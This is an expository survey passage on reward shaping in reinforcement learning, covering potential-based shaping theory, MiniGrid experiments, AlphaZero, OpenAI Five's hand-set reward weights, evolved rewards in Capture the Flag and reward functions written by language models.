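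Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, proved the general result in 2011. If a planner looks H steps ahead from the state s₀, the shaping rewards along each line telescope as usual, which leaves

score of a line = outcome rewards within H steps + γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

Every line starts at s₀, so the last term doesn't affect the choice. What remains is the score that a planner would give without any shaping if it simply rated the last state of each line by Φ. Chess programs do exactly this when they search a few moves ahead and count the material in the final position, a method for which Sorg and colleagues cite Claude Shannon's 1950 article on chess programming. To a planner, then, a potential is an evaluation function, and a bad potential misleads it in the same way as a bad evaluation. (Equal scores don't guarantee that every approximate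 planning algorithm will make equal choices, but they do for the three algorithms in the paper.)

A potential still has an advantage over a plain bonus when the lookahead includes the later penalty that cancels its reward. If the lookahead includes the opponent getting a new queen two moves after losing the old one, the potential gives the planner no net reward for the capture, while a plain bonus still counts in full.

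How far must a planner look before the potential cannot mislead it? Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, derive a condition for training episodes that stop after H steps, and the same inequality works for a planner that looks H steps ahead. Let rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and potentials between 0 and Φ_max. The planner prefers the best policy to the second best if the difference between their true returns is larger than

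γᴴ · (Φ_max + R_max/(1 − γ))

The term R_max/(1 − γ) allows for everything the planner misses beyond its lookahead, and Φ_max allows for a potential that favors the wrong states. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and a difference of 0.1, a lookahead of 44 steps is enough without shaping. The guarantee takes 51 steps with potentials of up to 10, and 66 with potentials of up to 90. In the worst case, then, a potential can lengthen the lookahead the planner needs, even though its rewards cancel in the end. Without discounting, the formula gives no guarantee, and the lookahead has to reach the end of the game.

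### When a good potential shortens the search

The worst case assumes that the designer knows nothing. If Φ is instead the optimal value V*, the planner rates the last state of every line correctly, so a lookahead of one is enough. In the position with two moves, Φ would be 1 before the choice, 1 after the quiet move and 0.6 after the capture. The quiet move would therefore earn a shaping reward of 0 and the capture −0.4, so the planner would choose the quiet move, which is the right one. Roice (2024) similarly proves in *Goal Space Planning with Reward Shaping* that if Φ = V* and every state starts with the same estimated value, updating each state once is enough to produce an optimal policy.

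With V* itself, there would be nothing left to plan, but an approximation also helps. If the potential Φ is within ε of V* in every state, a planner that looks H moves ahead has a score for each first move that is off by at most γᴴε (apart from the constant Φ(s₀)), so the move it chooses is worse than the best one by at most 2γᴴε. With ε = 0.05 and no discounting, a planner that looks one move ahead loses at most 0.1 on that move. A potential can therefore shorten or lengthen the necessary search, depending on its accuracy.

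Canonaco and colleagues show the same effect in value iteration. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so a smaller initial error means fewer sweeps. With γ = 0.9, reducing the initial error from 1 to 0.1 guarantees any given level of accuracy 22 sweeps earlier. To get a potential that reduces the initial error, they solve a simplified version of the task and use its optimal values. For a maze of eight rooms, the simplified version contains only the rooms and the connections between them.

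Other researchers have explicitly aimed for a shorter search. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues used shaping to reward planners that cannot observe the full state for the quality of their information, aiming to improve planning without a longer lookahead. Rewards with the same optimal policies can require different planning depths, so *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (2023) proposes choosing the potential that minimizes a bound on this depth.

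Even perfect values do not help every planner equally. Sorg and colleagues tested a planner called Sparse Sampling, which saves time by sampling only a few outcomes of each action. This makes its estimates noisy, and choosing the highest of several noisy estimates favours those that are too high by chance. These errors arise at every level of the search, but a potential affects only the score of the last state. The test used small mazes with eight pits, where a fifth of the moves failed and the planner sampled two outcomes per action. With V* as the evaluation, planners that looked one step ahead did better than planners that looked three steps ahead, because V* was already exact and the deeper search only added noise.

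Sorg and colleagues then let a program adjust an unrestricted reward, with a separate number for each combination of state, action and next state. Agents with these rewards came close to optimal play at every depth tested and did better than agents with any of the potential-based rewards. Unlike a potential, an unrestricted reward can favour one of two equally long routes between the same two states, for example the one further from the pits, because the planner's noisy estimates do more damage near them.

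So the restriction that makes shaping safe for a perfect agent can make it less useful to a limited one, much as Sutton and Barto allowed in their exception to the warning about subgoals. But this program adjusted the rewards by measuring how much true reward the agent earned with them over tens of thousands of steps, an advantage designers often lack.

### A starting belief about queens

For an agent that learns instead of planning, potential-based shaping is equivalent to a starting belief. Wiewiora compared two Q-learning agents. One starts with the estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). After each step, Q-learning changes the estimate for the action just taken by a fixed fraction of an error term. For the agent with shaping, the error is

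r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

For the agent with the different start, it is

r + γ · max[Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same sum in a different order, so if both agents have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amount on every step and always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best. Both agents behave identically as long as their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values, which is true of almost all the usual rules, including greedy choice with occasional random moves.

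Suppose the designer sets Φ to 0.9 for positions where the opponent has lost their queen, but the agent wins only 60% of games from those positions. The agent behaves as if its initial estimate of their value were 0.9. If each game moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the result, the average error falls from 0.3 to about 0.03 after 22 games. With a plain bonus of 0.9 for capturing the queen, the estimate for the capture rises towards 1.5, and more games do not correct it.

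Wiewiora proved the equivalence for Q-learning and stated that it extends to Sarsa, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, and to other methods that update one estimate from the next. This includes versions with eligibility traces, which pass each update back to several earlier steps. Roice wrote out the proof for Sarsa with traces. The equivalence requires a fixed potential and, in its exact form, a table with a separate entry for each state and action, because changing one estimate in a neural network also changes others. It also doesn't cover methods that adjust the policy directly, although shaping affects them in a related way.

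Wiewiora concluded that, for agents that use a table, designers should set the starting estimates and leave the rewards alone. Sutton and Barto give very similar advice when they suggest putting chess knowledge into the initial value estimates. Wiewiora also warned, based on the equivalence, that a potential can make the search for the goal exponentially slow if it starts the agent's estimates below the true values, as in Koenig and Simmons's result.

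Proofs of policy invariance don't address this risk. As Bahrpeyma points out, they establish that shaping is safe, not that it is beneficial. For instance, in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's progress scores as a potential and conclude that poor scores can slow learning but not change the optimal policies. They confirmed that the optimal policies didn't change in a three-state task with potentials 10 to 20 times as large as the ordinary rewards. But they did so by calculating the returns of all four policies, without training an agent, and they leave learning speed to later work.

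### Walls, lava and a limited view

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested how much the choice of potential matters to an agent that has to learn. They trained agents with PPO in two MiniGrid tasks on a 9×9 grid. In one, a wall with a single opening separates the agent from the goal. In the other, a line of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with a reward of 0. The map changes every episode. An agent that reaches the goal earns up to 1, slightly less the longer it takes. Each episode lasts at most 324 steps.

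The agent has no memory and sees only a window of 7×7 or 5×5 squares. A program computes the potential from the full map as minus the distance to the goal, scaled to be −1 at the start. The distance is either a straight line, which ignores walls and lava, or the shortest open path. The researchers ran each combination of reward, task and window ten times for three million steps each, 160 runs in all, and registered their main comparisons in advance.

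The table shows the average success rate over all of training, so faster learning gives a higher number. The number in brackets is how many of the ten runs never learned the task.

| Task and window | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) |
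| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) |

In the lava task, the shortest-path potential clearly helped, though with the larger window its advantage over no shaping was only just statistically significant. Agents without shaping soon learned to avoid the lava but often failed to find the opening, and the shortest-path potential helped them get through it. The straight-line potential had no detectable benefit. In the wall task with the small window, it significantly slowed learning, although it did not change the optimal policy.

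The straight-line potential also led agents into the lava, because potential-based shaping rewarded them for ending the episode there. The potential must be zero at the end of an episode for the guarantee to hold, and it is negative everywhere else. An agent that steps into lava from a square with a potential of −0.5 therefore receives a shaping reward of 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5, while the best step towards the goal from there gives only about 0.12.

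This doesn't make the lava a good choice overall. The discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the episode ends in lava or at the goal, and only the goal brings the outcome reward as well. But dying brings the remaining shaping reward all at once, and an agent that has never reached the goal has no reason to prefer the slower way. During the first 500,000 steps with the larger window, 53% of training episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 29% with the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping. With the smaller window, the figures were 58%, 43% and 19%. (The death rates were not among the registered comparisons.)

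Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to fix this by lowering the potential of squares next to the lava, but learning was no faster. The final potential must still be zero, so this change cannot penalise the fatal step itself. It may also discourage the agent from using the opening, which lies in the same row as the lava.

Finally, they used the straight-line distance for a plain bonus, rewarding steps that brought the agent closer without penalizing steps away. None of the 20 runs learned either task. Stepping back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including turns, and repeating this forever yields a return of about 2, comparable to the return for reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping with the same distances often didn't help, but most of those agents still learned.

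### Settling on the subgoal too early

An agent corrects its starting estimates only where it has experience. In the earlier example, where a missing queen has a potential of 0.9, the agent tries the capture, wins 60% of the games, and lowers its estimate to 0.6. The quiet move starts at 0, and the agent won't see its true value until random exploration produces that move and all four of the mating moves that follow. Until then, it keeps taking the queen. An agent with only the outcome reward can also get stuck on the capture once it has won some games that way, but it has no reason to favour the capture before then.

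The lava task is probably the closest experimental parallel. In tests with the larger window, agents with the straight-line potential ran out of time without crossing the line in 23% of episodes, compared with 6% for agents with the shortest-path potential. An agent that follows the straight line approaches the barrier at the wrong place and may then have to move further from the goal to find the opening.

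Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a 2026 study by Zhang and others in which drones flew among obstacles at nine metres per second. The drones reached their destination in 44% of flights when the reward used the shortest open path, and in none when it used the straight line. The reward did not have the exact potential-based form, so the study shows the danger of a misleading subgoal more than a drawback specific to potentials. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also cite a 2019 study by Trott and others, in which agents settled on inferior solutions even though the distance reward left the best solution unchanged.

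### Rewards of the wrong size

Multiplying a potential by ten, or adding a constant to it while keeping the final states at zero, leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but both changes affect how an agent learns. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) demonstrated this by giving Q-learning agents the best possible potential, Φ = V*, on a 25 by 25 grid. With this potential, the best action in every state earned a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other action earned less. The agent learned quickly when all its estimates started at 0, but when they started at −1 or 1, it had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

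The starting value of the estimates can interfere with learning from shaped rewards. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose the goal is 20 steps away and gives a reward of 1. A step in the wrong direction gives a shaped reward of about −0.03. If every estimate starts at −1, the update moves the estimate for this action towards −0.03 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.93. The bad action now looks better than the untried actions, which are still at −1, so the agent repeats it. If every estimate starts at 1, the best action moves towards 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and looks worse than all the untried ones. In general, the first update raises an estimate only if the shaped reward is larger than (1 − γ) times the starting value.

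Müller and Kudenko therefore add a constant to the potential to compensate for the starting estimates and for any ordinary reward on each step. This is useful in neural networks, where a designer cannot easily set the starting estimates. In their experiments with such networks, adding the constant improved shaping.

Increasing the scale instead can cause a problem at the goal. On the last step, the agent receives the outcome reward minus Φ(s), because the final potential is zero. If the goal's reward is 1 and the square before it has a potential of 5, an agent that reaches the goal for the first time receives −4. Its total reward is still right because it received the 5 on the way, but if its estimates started at 0, the update lowers its estimate for the step that reached the goal, as if that step were a mistake. Müller and Kudenko conclude that, with estimates starting at 0, potentials should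 stay between 0 and the goal's reward. Adding a large constant can cause the same problem at final states, since the constant doesn't apply there.

Potentials that change in very small steps can also penalise progress. Suppose Φ rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 200 steps and γ is 0.99. Each step forward raises the potential by 0.005, but discounting removes 1% of the potential reached. Once Φ passes about one half, every step towards the goal earns a negative shaping reward. The shaping rewards still cancel correctly over the whole run, but a learner's first updates depend on single steps.

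### Noise in the learning signal

Many modern agents use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. These methods make an action more likely if the return after it was high and less likely if it was low. They usually subtract a baseline from the return, a number that depends on the state but not on the action. The baseline doesn't change the average adjustment, but a good one makes individual adjustments much less noisy. Canonaco and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping amounts to using Φ as the baseline, so shaping with accurate values reduces the noise.

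Inaccurate values of Φ can make learning noisier. Suppose the agent wins 60% of the time from the position after the capture. With Φ = 0.6, the remaining shaped return is 0.4 after a win and −0.6 after a loss. With Φ = 50, it is −49 after a win and −50 after a loss. The difference is 1 in both cases, but the average squared return is 0.24 in the first and about 2,440 in the second. With Φ = 50, the agent would make every action in the game less likely, whether it won or lost, and the small difference between winning and losing would emerge only over a very large number of games.

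Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that shaping can strongly affect how much results vary between runs, though they did not measure the noise in individual updates. In the lava task with the larger window, the standard deviation of the average success rate across ten runs was 0.32 without shaping and 0.09 with the shortest-path potential. In the wall task with the smaller window, the same kind of potential raised the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.45, because some runs learned well and others learned nothing.

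### A harder value function to learn

Methods such as PPO don't depend on Φ for a baseline, because they train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state and subtract that estimate. A critic that has fully adapted to the shaping cancels it exactly, so even a potential of 50 adds no noise. Roice also expects PPO to gain little from potential-based shaping, but for a different reason: it updates the policy using the discounted sum of all rewards, in which the intermediate potentials cancel. However, the critic must first learn V − Φ instead of V, and V − Φ can be the more complicated function if Φ approximates V poorly.

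*Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) uses estimates of the remaining distance to the goal as potentials, and points out that even exact distances need a correction. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.9. With 20 steps to go, the true value is −8.8 because later rewards count for less, but the plain distance gives a potential of −20. The agent still has to learn the difference of 11.2, which shrinks to 0.1 when only two steps remain. Discounting the distance before using it as a potential corrects this.

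A limited view makes the difference harder to learn. In the experiments with walls and lava, the potential was calculated from the full map, while the critic received only the squares around the agent. Two places can look identical in that view but have very different potentials, in which case the critic cannot predict the shaping rewards that will follow, however long it trains.

This may be why the shortest-path potential failed in three of the ten runs on the wall task with the small window, a task that every agent without shaping learned. The failed agents went in circles until time ran out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected the small positive shaping reward that an agent gets even for standing still when the potential is negative and γ = 0.99. Running out of time gave the failed agents a higher undiscounted return (2.5 to 2.8) than reaching the goal (2.1). So they added 1 to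 the potential, which turned the reward for standing still into a penalty, but two of ten new runs still failed. They now suggest that the critic may be unable to learn V − Φ from a small window, or that PPO's automatic rescaling of rewards may be responsible, but they tested neither explanation.

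## How game agents have used subgoal rewards

The agents in those experiments crossed a nine-by-nine grid. Chess, Go and modern video games are much harder, and the designers of agents for them have treated subgoals differently. DeepMind gave its chess and Go program AlphaZero no subgoal rewards. OpenAI gave its agent for the video game Dota 2 twenty subgoal rewards and chose their weights by hand. DeepMind used an evolutionary process to set the weights for its Capture the Flag agents. More recently, researchers have used language and vision models to generate the rewards.

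### AlphaZero: no subgoal rewards

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). Its only reward was the result of the game, as Sutton and Barto recommend. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), it became stronger than the best earlier programs in all three games with a single architecture.

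The program has a neural network that takes a position as input and gives two outputs. One is an estimate v of the result, and the other is a probability P for each legal move. Before every move, AlphaZero runs a search that uses both. The search repeatedly follows a line of play until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined, and the network then estimates the result from there. At each point along the line, the search follows the move with the highest score

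Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average estimate over the positions examined after the move, n is how many times the search has tried the move, N is how many times it has tried any move from the same position, and c is a constant.

In the position with two moves, suppose the network gives capturing the queen a probability of 0.8 and the quiet move 0.1. After 100 tries, the search has followed the capture 90 times, with an average estimate of 0.6, and the quiet move once, with an estimate of 0.5. With c = 1, the capture scores 0.6 + 0.8 × 10/91, or about 0.69, and the quiet move scores 0.5 + 0.1 × 10/2 = 1. The search therefore tries the quiet move again. If it finds the checkmate, the average for that move rises and the search keeps choosing it.

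After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log P

where z is the actual result and π is the share of tries that the search gave to each move. (The full formula also has a term that keeps the network's weights small.) The first part corrects the estimate of the result, and the second teaches the network to suggest the moves that the search preferred.

Self-play solves much of the exploration problem. In the 20-step task, an untrained agent fails about a million times before it earns its first reward. A program that plays against itself avoids this delay, because every game that isn't a draw gives one side a win and the other a loss, however badly both play. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the program, so winning never becomes trivial. Skinner got a similar effect with the Dalmatian by raising the requirement stripe by stripe.

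Credit assignment is easier for AlphaZero too. Its reward is sparse, but it uses the result of each game as a training example for every position in that game, so the result doesn't have to be passed back one step at a time. Many of these examples are misleading, since the winner also made bad moves, but the errors average out over many games. The network also learns from the search, which shows on every move which alternatives turned out better.

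Search and learning also help each other find more distant wins. Suppose the network recognises a won position only when checkmate is at most two moves away. The quiet move forces checkmate on the fifth move, so the network alone would miss it. If the search gets three moves down that line, it reaches a position the network recognises, and AlphaZero plays the quiet move and wins. After learning from such games, the network recognises wins five moves away, and the same search can find wins eight moves away.

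The estimate v serves the purpose that a designer might have intended for a queen bonus, and further games correct it. The estimate also reduces how much the program needs to search. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program at the time, examined 70 million.

DeepMind compared AlphaZero with other programs but not with a version that received rewards for captures, so none of this proves that such rewards would have hurt it. It is also unclear what a designer would have rewarded in Go. *Learning to Play* notes that nobody had found successful rules of thumb for judging Go positions, and Zhai and colleagues leave Go out of their list of games with one-time subgoals because they consider its subgoals ambiguous.

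### OpenAI Five: twenty weights set by hand

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which in April 2019 became the first AI system to beat the world champions at an esports game. In Dota 2, each team controls five characters, called heroes, and wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy base. Heroes become stronger by collecting gold and experience. Towers guard the roads to each base, and barracks stand at its entrances.

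According to Berner and colleagues, a chess game lasts about 80 moves and a Go game about 150. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI Five takes some 20,000 actions, each from 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, with most of the map hidden from it. Its network chooses each action directly, without searching ahead. The network is trained with PPO through self-play, with four-fifths of its games against the latest version and the rest against older ones.

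Discounting shows why the outcome reward alone would have been of little use at first. Berner and colleagues describe the discount factor by a horizon

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the length of a step, 0.133 seconds. A reward that lies one horizon in the future counts for about 37% of its full amount. Their small-scale experiments used a horizon of 180 seconds, so a win that comes after 45 minutes is 15 horizons away at the start of the game. The reward of 5 for winning is then worth about 0.0000015, less than a thousandth of what the agent gets for a single point of experience.

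OpenAI's team chose what to reward at the start of the project, based on its knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes. All rewards except the one for winning shrink as the game goes on, and are multiplied by 0.6 for every ten minutes played. The table shows some of their values at different times.

| Event | Start | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
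| Destroying a barracks | 6 | 2.79 | 1.30 | 0.60 |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Gaining 100 experience | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Losing one's hero | −1 | −0.46 | −0.22 | −0.10 |

Every hero on the team receives the rewards for winning and for buildings, while gold, experience and deaths affect only the reward of the hero concerned. The original list gives 0.006 per unit of gold and 0.002 for experience, presumably per point, since it names no unit. A tower or barracks yields two-thirds of its reward gradually as it loses health and the last third when it is destroyed.

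The shrinking factor was meant to keep training from neglecting the opening. Heroes become far more powerful during a game, so without the factor, the late game would produce most of the reward.

### Why a barracks could pay more than a win

At the start of a game, the reward for destroying one barracks is larger than the reward for winning. But the factor of 0.6 brings it below the winning reward of 5 in less than four minutes, long before a team can normally destroy a barracks. By minute 30, it is about a quarter of the winning reward.

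A team can also destroy each barracks only once, and doing so helps it win because its creeps (computer-controlled soldiers that attack along the roads) become stronger. Towers resemble the pellets in Pacman even more closely. As Zhai and colleagues point out, a team has to destroy the three towers along a road before it can attack the base from there, so every win includes rewards for towers.

The barracks reward can still cause a detour. Suppose that at minute 30 a team can either win immediately or first destroy another barracks, which delays the win by t seconds. Ignoring smaller rewards, winning immediately is worth 5, while the detour is worth 6.3 · e^(−t/H). With a horizon H of 180 seconds, the detour has the higher return only if it takes less than about 41 seconds. With a horizon of 840 seconds, which OpenAI Five had by the end of training, the limit is a little over three minutes.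 The agent therefore has a reason to take short detours, but it soon runs out of barracks, so it can't delay the win forever this way.

Rewarding gold and experience is riskier, because heroes can keep collecting them. Two copies of the same agent could leave each other alone and gather gold indefinitely, much as the boat in CoastRunners kept returning to its targets. OpenAI prevented this by subtracting the enemy team's average reward from every hero's reward. If both teams gather gold at the same rate, neither team earns any net reward. A team that is ahead can still gain reward from a longer game, but the shrinking factor limits how much. From minute 30 onwards, a permanent advantage of 1 per minute before shrinking adds up to at most 4.2.

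The subtraction also doubles the difference in reward between winning and losing, since the winners receive 5 and the losers −5. If future rewards are not discounted, destroying an extra barracks at minute 30 is therefore worth at most as much reward as a 13-percentage-point increase in the probability of winning, compared with 60 points at the start of the game.

Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping and say that its guarantee does not apply to them. The reward for a hero's health comes closest. If x is the fraction of health that remains, the agent receives twice the change in

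(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

so healing roughly returns what an injury cost. The curve makes the last bit of health the most valuable. Losing the first half costs 0.56 and losing the second half costs 1.44, before the factor for game time. The reward for gold, in contrast, is permanent, and the agent keeps it even if the hero later loses the gold.

Some of the weights have surprising signs. Killing an enemy hero carries a penalty of 0.6, although players consider it good. The agent is also rewarded for the large amounts of gold and experience a kill brings, and without the penalty the total would be too high. A designer who rewards several related subgoals has to check their combined total.

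### Changing the weights during training

OpenAI never phased out the subgoal rewards, but two other settings changed their influence as the agent improved. One of them, which Berner and colleagues call team spirit, determines how far heroes share rewards. If a hero earns ρ and the average for the team is ρ̄, the hero receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

for a team spirit of τ. Suppose one hero gains 100 gold at the start of the game, worth 0.6, and the other four gain nothing. With τ = 0.3, the hero receives 0.456 and each of the others 0.036. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.12. OpenAI wanted τ = 1, since the whole team wins or loses, but began at 0.3 because individual rewards made it clearer to each hero which of its own actions had helped.

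The other setting was the horizon, which rose from 60 to 840 seconds. A win ten minutes away is worth 0.0002 with a 60-second horizon and 2.4 with an 840-second one. Lengthening the horizon therefore gave winning more weight relative to nearby subgoals, although the list of rewards stayed the same. In a separate test, Berner and colleagues continued training an already trained agent with different horizons. Longer horizons gave better results up to the longest they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes.

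### Dota 2 with a reward only for winning

Berner and colleagues also trained an agent with only the outcome reward, in a small-scale experiment. They measured its skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which random play scores 0 and a player rated about 8.3 points above an opponent wins 80% of games. The agent reached 155, compared with about 100 for a program that OpenAI wrote by hand, which can beat beginners, and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions.

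The result surprised the researchers, who had expected the subgoal rewards to matter more. The agent without them did learn much more slowly. It played the opening poorly, though it learned to coordinate fights later in the game. Its poor opening fits the credit assignment problem, because the opening is furthest from the only reward.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the subgoals, because the agent with the outcome reward had a horizon of one hour and the agent with subgoal rewards had a horizon of 180 seconds. Some difference was hard to avoid, since a win 45 minutes away counts for almost nothing under the shorter horizon. The experiment also does not show whether the slower agent would eventually have caught up, as the Pacman agent without pellet rewards did.

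Even if subgoal rewards weakened OpenAI Five, it still beat the champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, although this figure includes 3,140 games that human players abandoned. Berner and colleagues think the rewards probably influenced its style of play. To find out whether they also made it weaker, a designer would have to train an equally strong agent without them.

### Capture the Flag: weights that evolve

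OpenAI's team had to guess how much a tower is worth compared with a win. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg and colleagues (2018) instead used competition between agents to set such values. Their agents played Capture the Flag in Quake III Arena, a shooting game in which each team tries to steal the other's flag and bring it home. The agents received only the screen pixels and game points as input.

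Each agent in a population had its own internal reward, which combined the sparse reward for winning with rewards for events such as capturing a flag. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the training as two nested processes. In the inner process, each agent uses reinforcement learning to maximise its internal reward. In the outer process, the population evolves as altered copies of better agents replace those that perform poorly. The alterations include changes to the reward weights.

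The inner process searches for the policy that earns the most reward under an agent's reward weights. The outer process searches for the weights whose learned policy wins the most matches. The internal reward plays no part in deciding which agents survive, so an agent can earn a lot of it and still be eliminated.

The same procedure could find a bonus for taking the queen in chess. Suppose a population contains agents with bonuses of 0, 0.3 and 0.5. At first, the agents without a bonus may lose most games because they have hardly learned anything. Later, in positions like the one with two moves, agents with a bonus of 0.5 take the queen and win 60% of the time, while those with 0.3 play the quiet move and always win. The population would then shift towards 0.3 without anyone calculating the limit of 0.4. If smaller bonuses later worked better, the population could shift again, so the procedure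 can also phase out a reward that helps only early in training.

Subtle errors in the weights are harder to remove in this way. It takes about 2,500 matches to reduce the standard error of a win rate to one percentage point, which is half the difference between an agent that wins 50% of its matches and one that wins 52%. The process also requires training a whole population of agents instead of one. It selects agents by how well they currently play, so it may discard weights that slow learning but would eventually lead to better play.

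In a tournament, the trained agents won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, participants also rated the agents as more collaborative than the humans. The agents used other new methods, including a policy that works on several timescales, so these results can't be credited to the evolved rewards alone.

### Rewards written by language models

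A language model can write down subgoals for a new game in seconds. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how useful rewards for such subgoals are in MiniGrid, where Zhai and colleagues had rewarded agents for keys and doors. Claude Haiku 4.5 received a description of the task and wrote a reward function as a short program, which could store information during an episode, for example to give the bonus for a key only once. A PPO agent then trained on the reward for 3,000 episodes.

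In one version, the language model had one attempt at writing its program. In another, an agent first trained for 500 episodes, and the language model then received the results and a warning about likely faults. It could revise its program this way up to three times. The table shows average success rates at the end of training over ten runs. The last column gives the rates for rewards that the researchers wrote themselves.

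| Task | No subgoal rewards | Single attempt | With revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The rewards helped most in DoorKey and KeyCorridor, where the agent has to find a key and open a door. In FourRooms and LavaGap, where it mainly has to navigate, agents did best without any extra reward. BlockedUnlockPickup, in which the agent must also move a ball out of the way, was too hard for every method.

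When a single attempt failed, the most damaging fault was usually a small reward that the agent could collect on every step. One program for DoorKey gave 0.02 for each move forward, so fifty moves gave as much reward as reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. In other cases, the language model made errors about the game's interface, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to have much effect.

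The outcome depended almost entirely on which program the language model wrote, and very little on luck in exploration. When Wang and colleagues repeated the DoorKey training with one fixed program, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 47.5 with ten different programs.

If the agent's average training reward is above 0.5 but it succeeds in fewer than 20% of episodes, the language model receives a warning that its program may be rewarding the wrong thing. Knox and colleagues had recommended measuring reward and success separately for the same reason. This test is sometimes wrong, however. In a small comparison with three runs per version, removing it raised success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, apparently because it had been prompting unnecessary changes.

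Simulated running tasks have no clear moment of success, so their success rate is always zero and the test flagged a problem every time. In response, the language model removed useful parts of the reward. For a one-legged hopping robot, training longer on the original reward gave a return of 882, while using the revised rewards for the same total number of episodes gave 525.

Further experiments suggest that much of the benefit came from better instructions rather than the revisions. When the language model received only the numerical results and a request to improve the program, its revised rewards reached 68.6% in DoorKey and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. Adding a general list of common faults, with no diagnosis of the particular program, raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%. Wang and colleagues then gave three language models the list and a full description of the interface before their first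 attempt.

| Language model | Task | First attempt | After revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey, 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey, 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey, 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Stronger models mostly wrote better rewards at the first attempt, so Haiku's failures with a short prompt are weak evidence of what language models can do in general. Another remedy that takes little compute is to have the model write three programs, try each briefly and keep the best, which raised the success rate in DoorKey to 92.3%. Selection among the Capture the Flag agents worked similarly, on a larger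 scale.

### Turning a model's judgement into a potential

If a model's subgoals may be wrong, potential-based shaping looks like the natural safeguard. The progress scores that Hounwanou and colleagues use as a potential depend on the agent's current subgoal g:

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

Their claim that this preserves the optimal policies holds while the subgoal stays the same, but it has a gap when the subgoal changes. Suppose there is no discounting, the score is 1 when the agent has picked up the key, and the next subgoal is the door, whose score starts at 0. The shaping rewards for the key add up to 1, and the following step subtracts the door's score of 0 instead of the key's score of 1. The agent therefore keeps the full amount, as it would with a plain bonus. Their three-state check could not reveal this because its potential didn't depend on a subgoal. Closing the gap requires using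 the new subgoal in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′), so that the shaping reward subtracts the old score when the subgoal changes.

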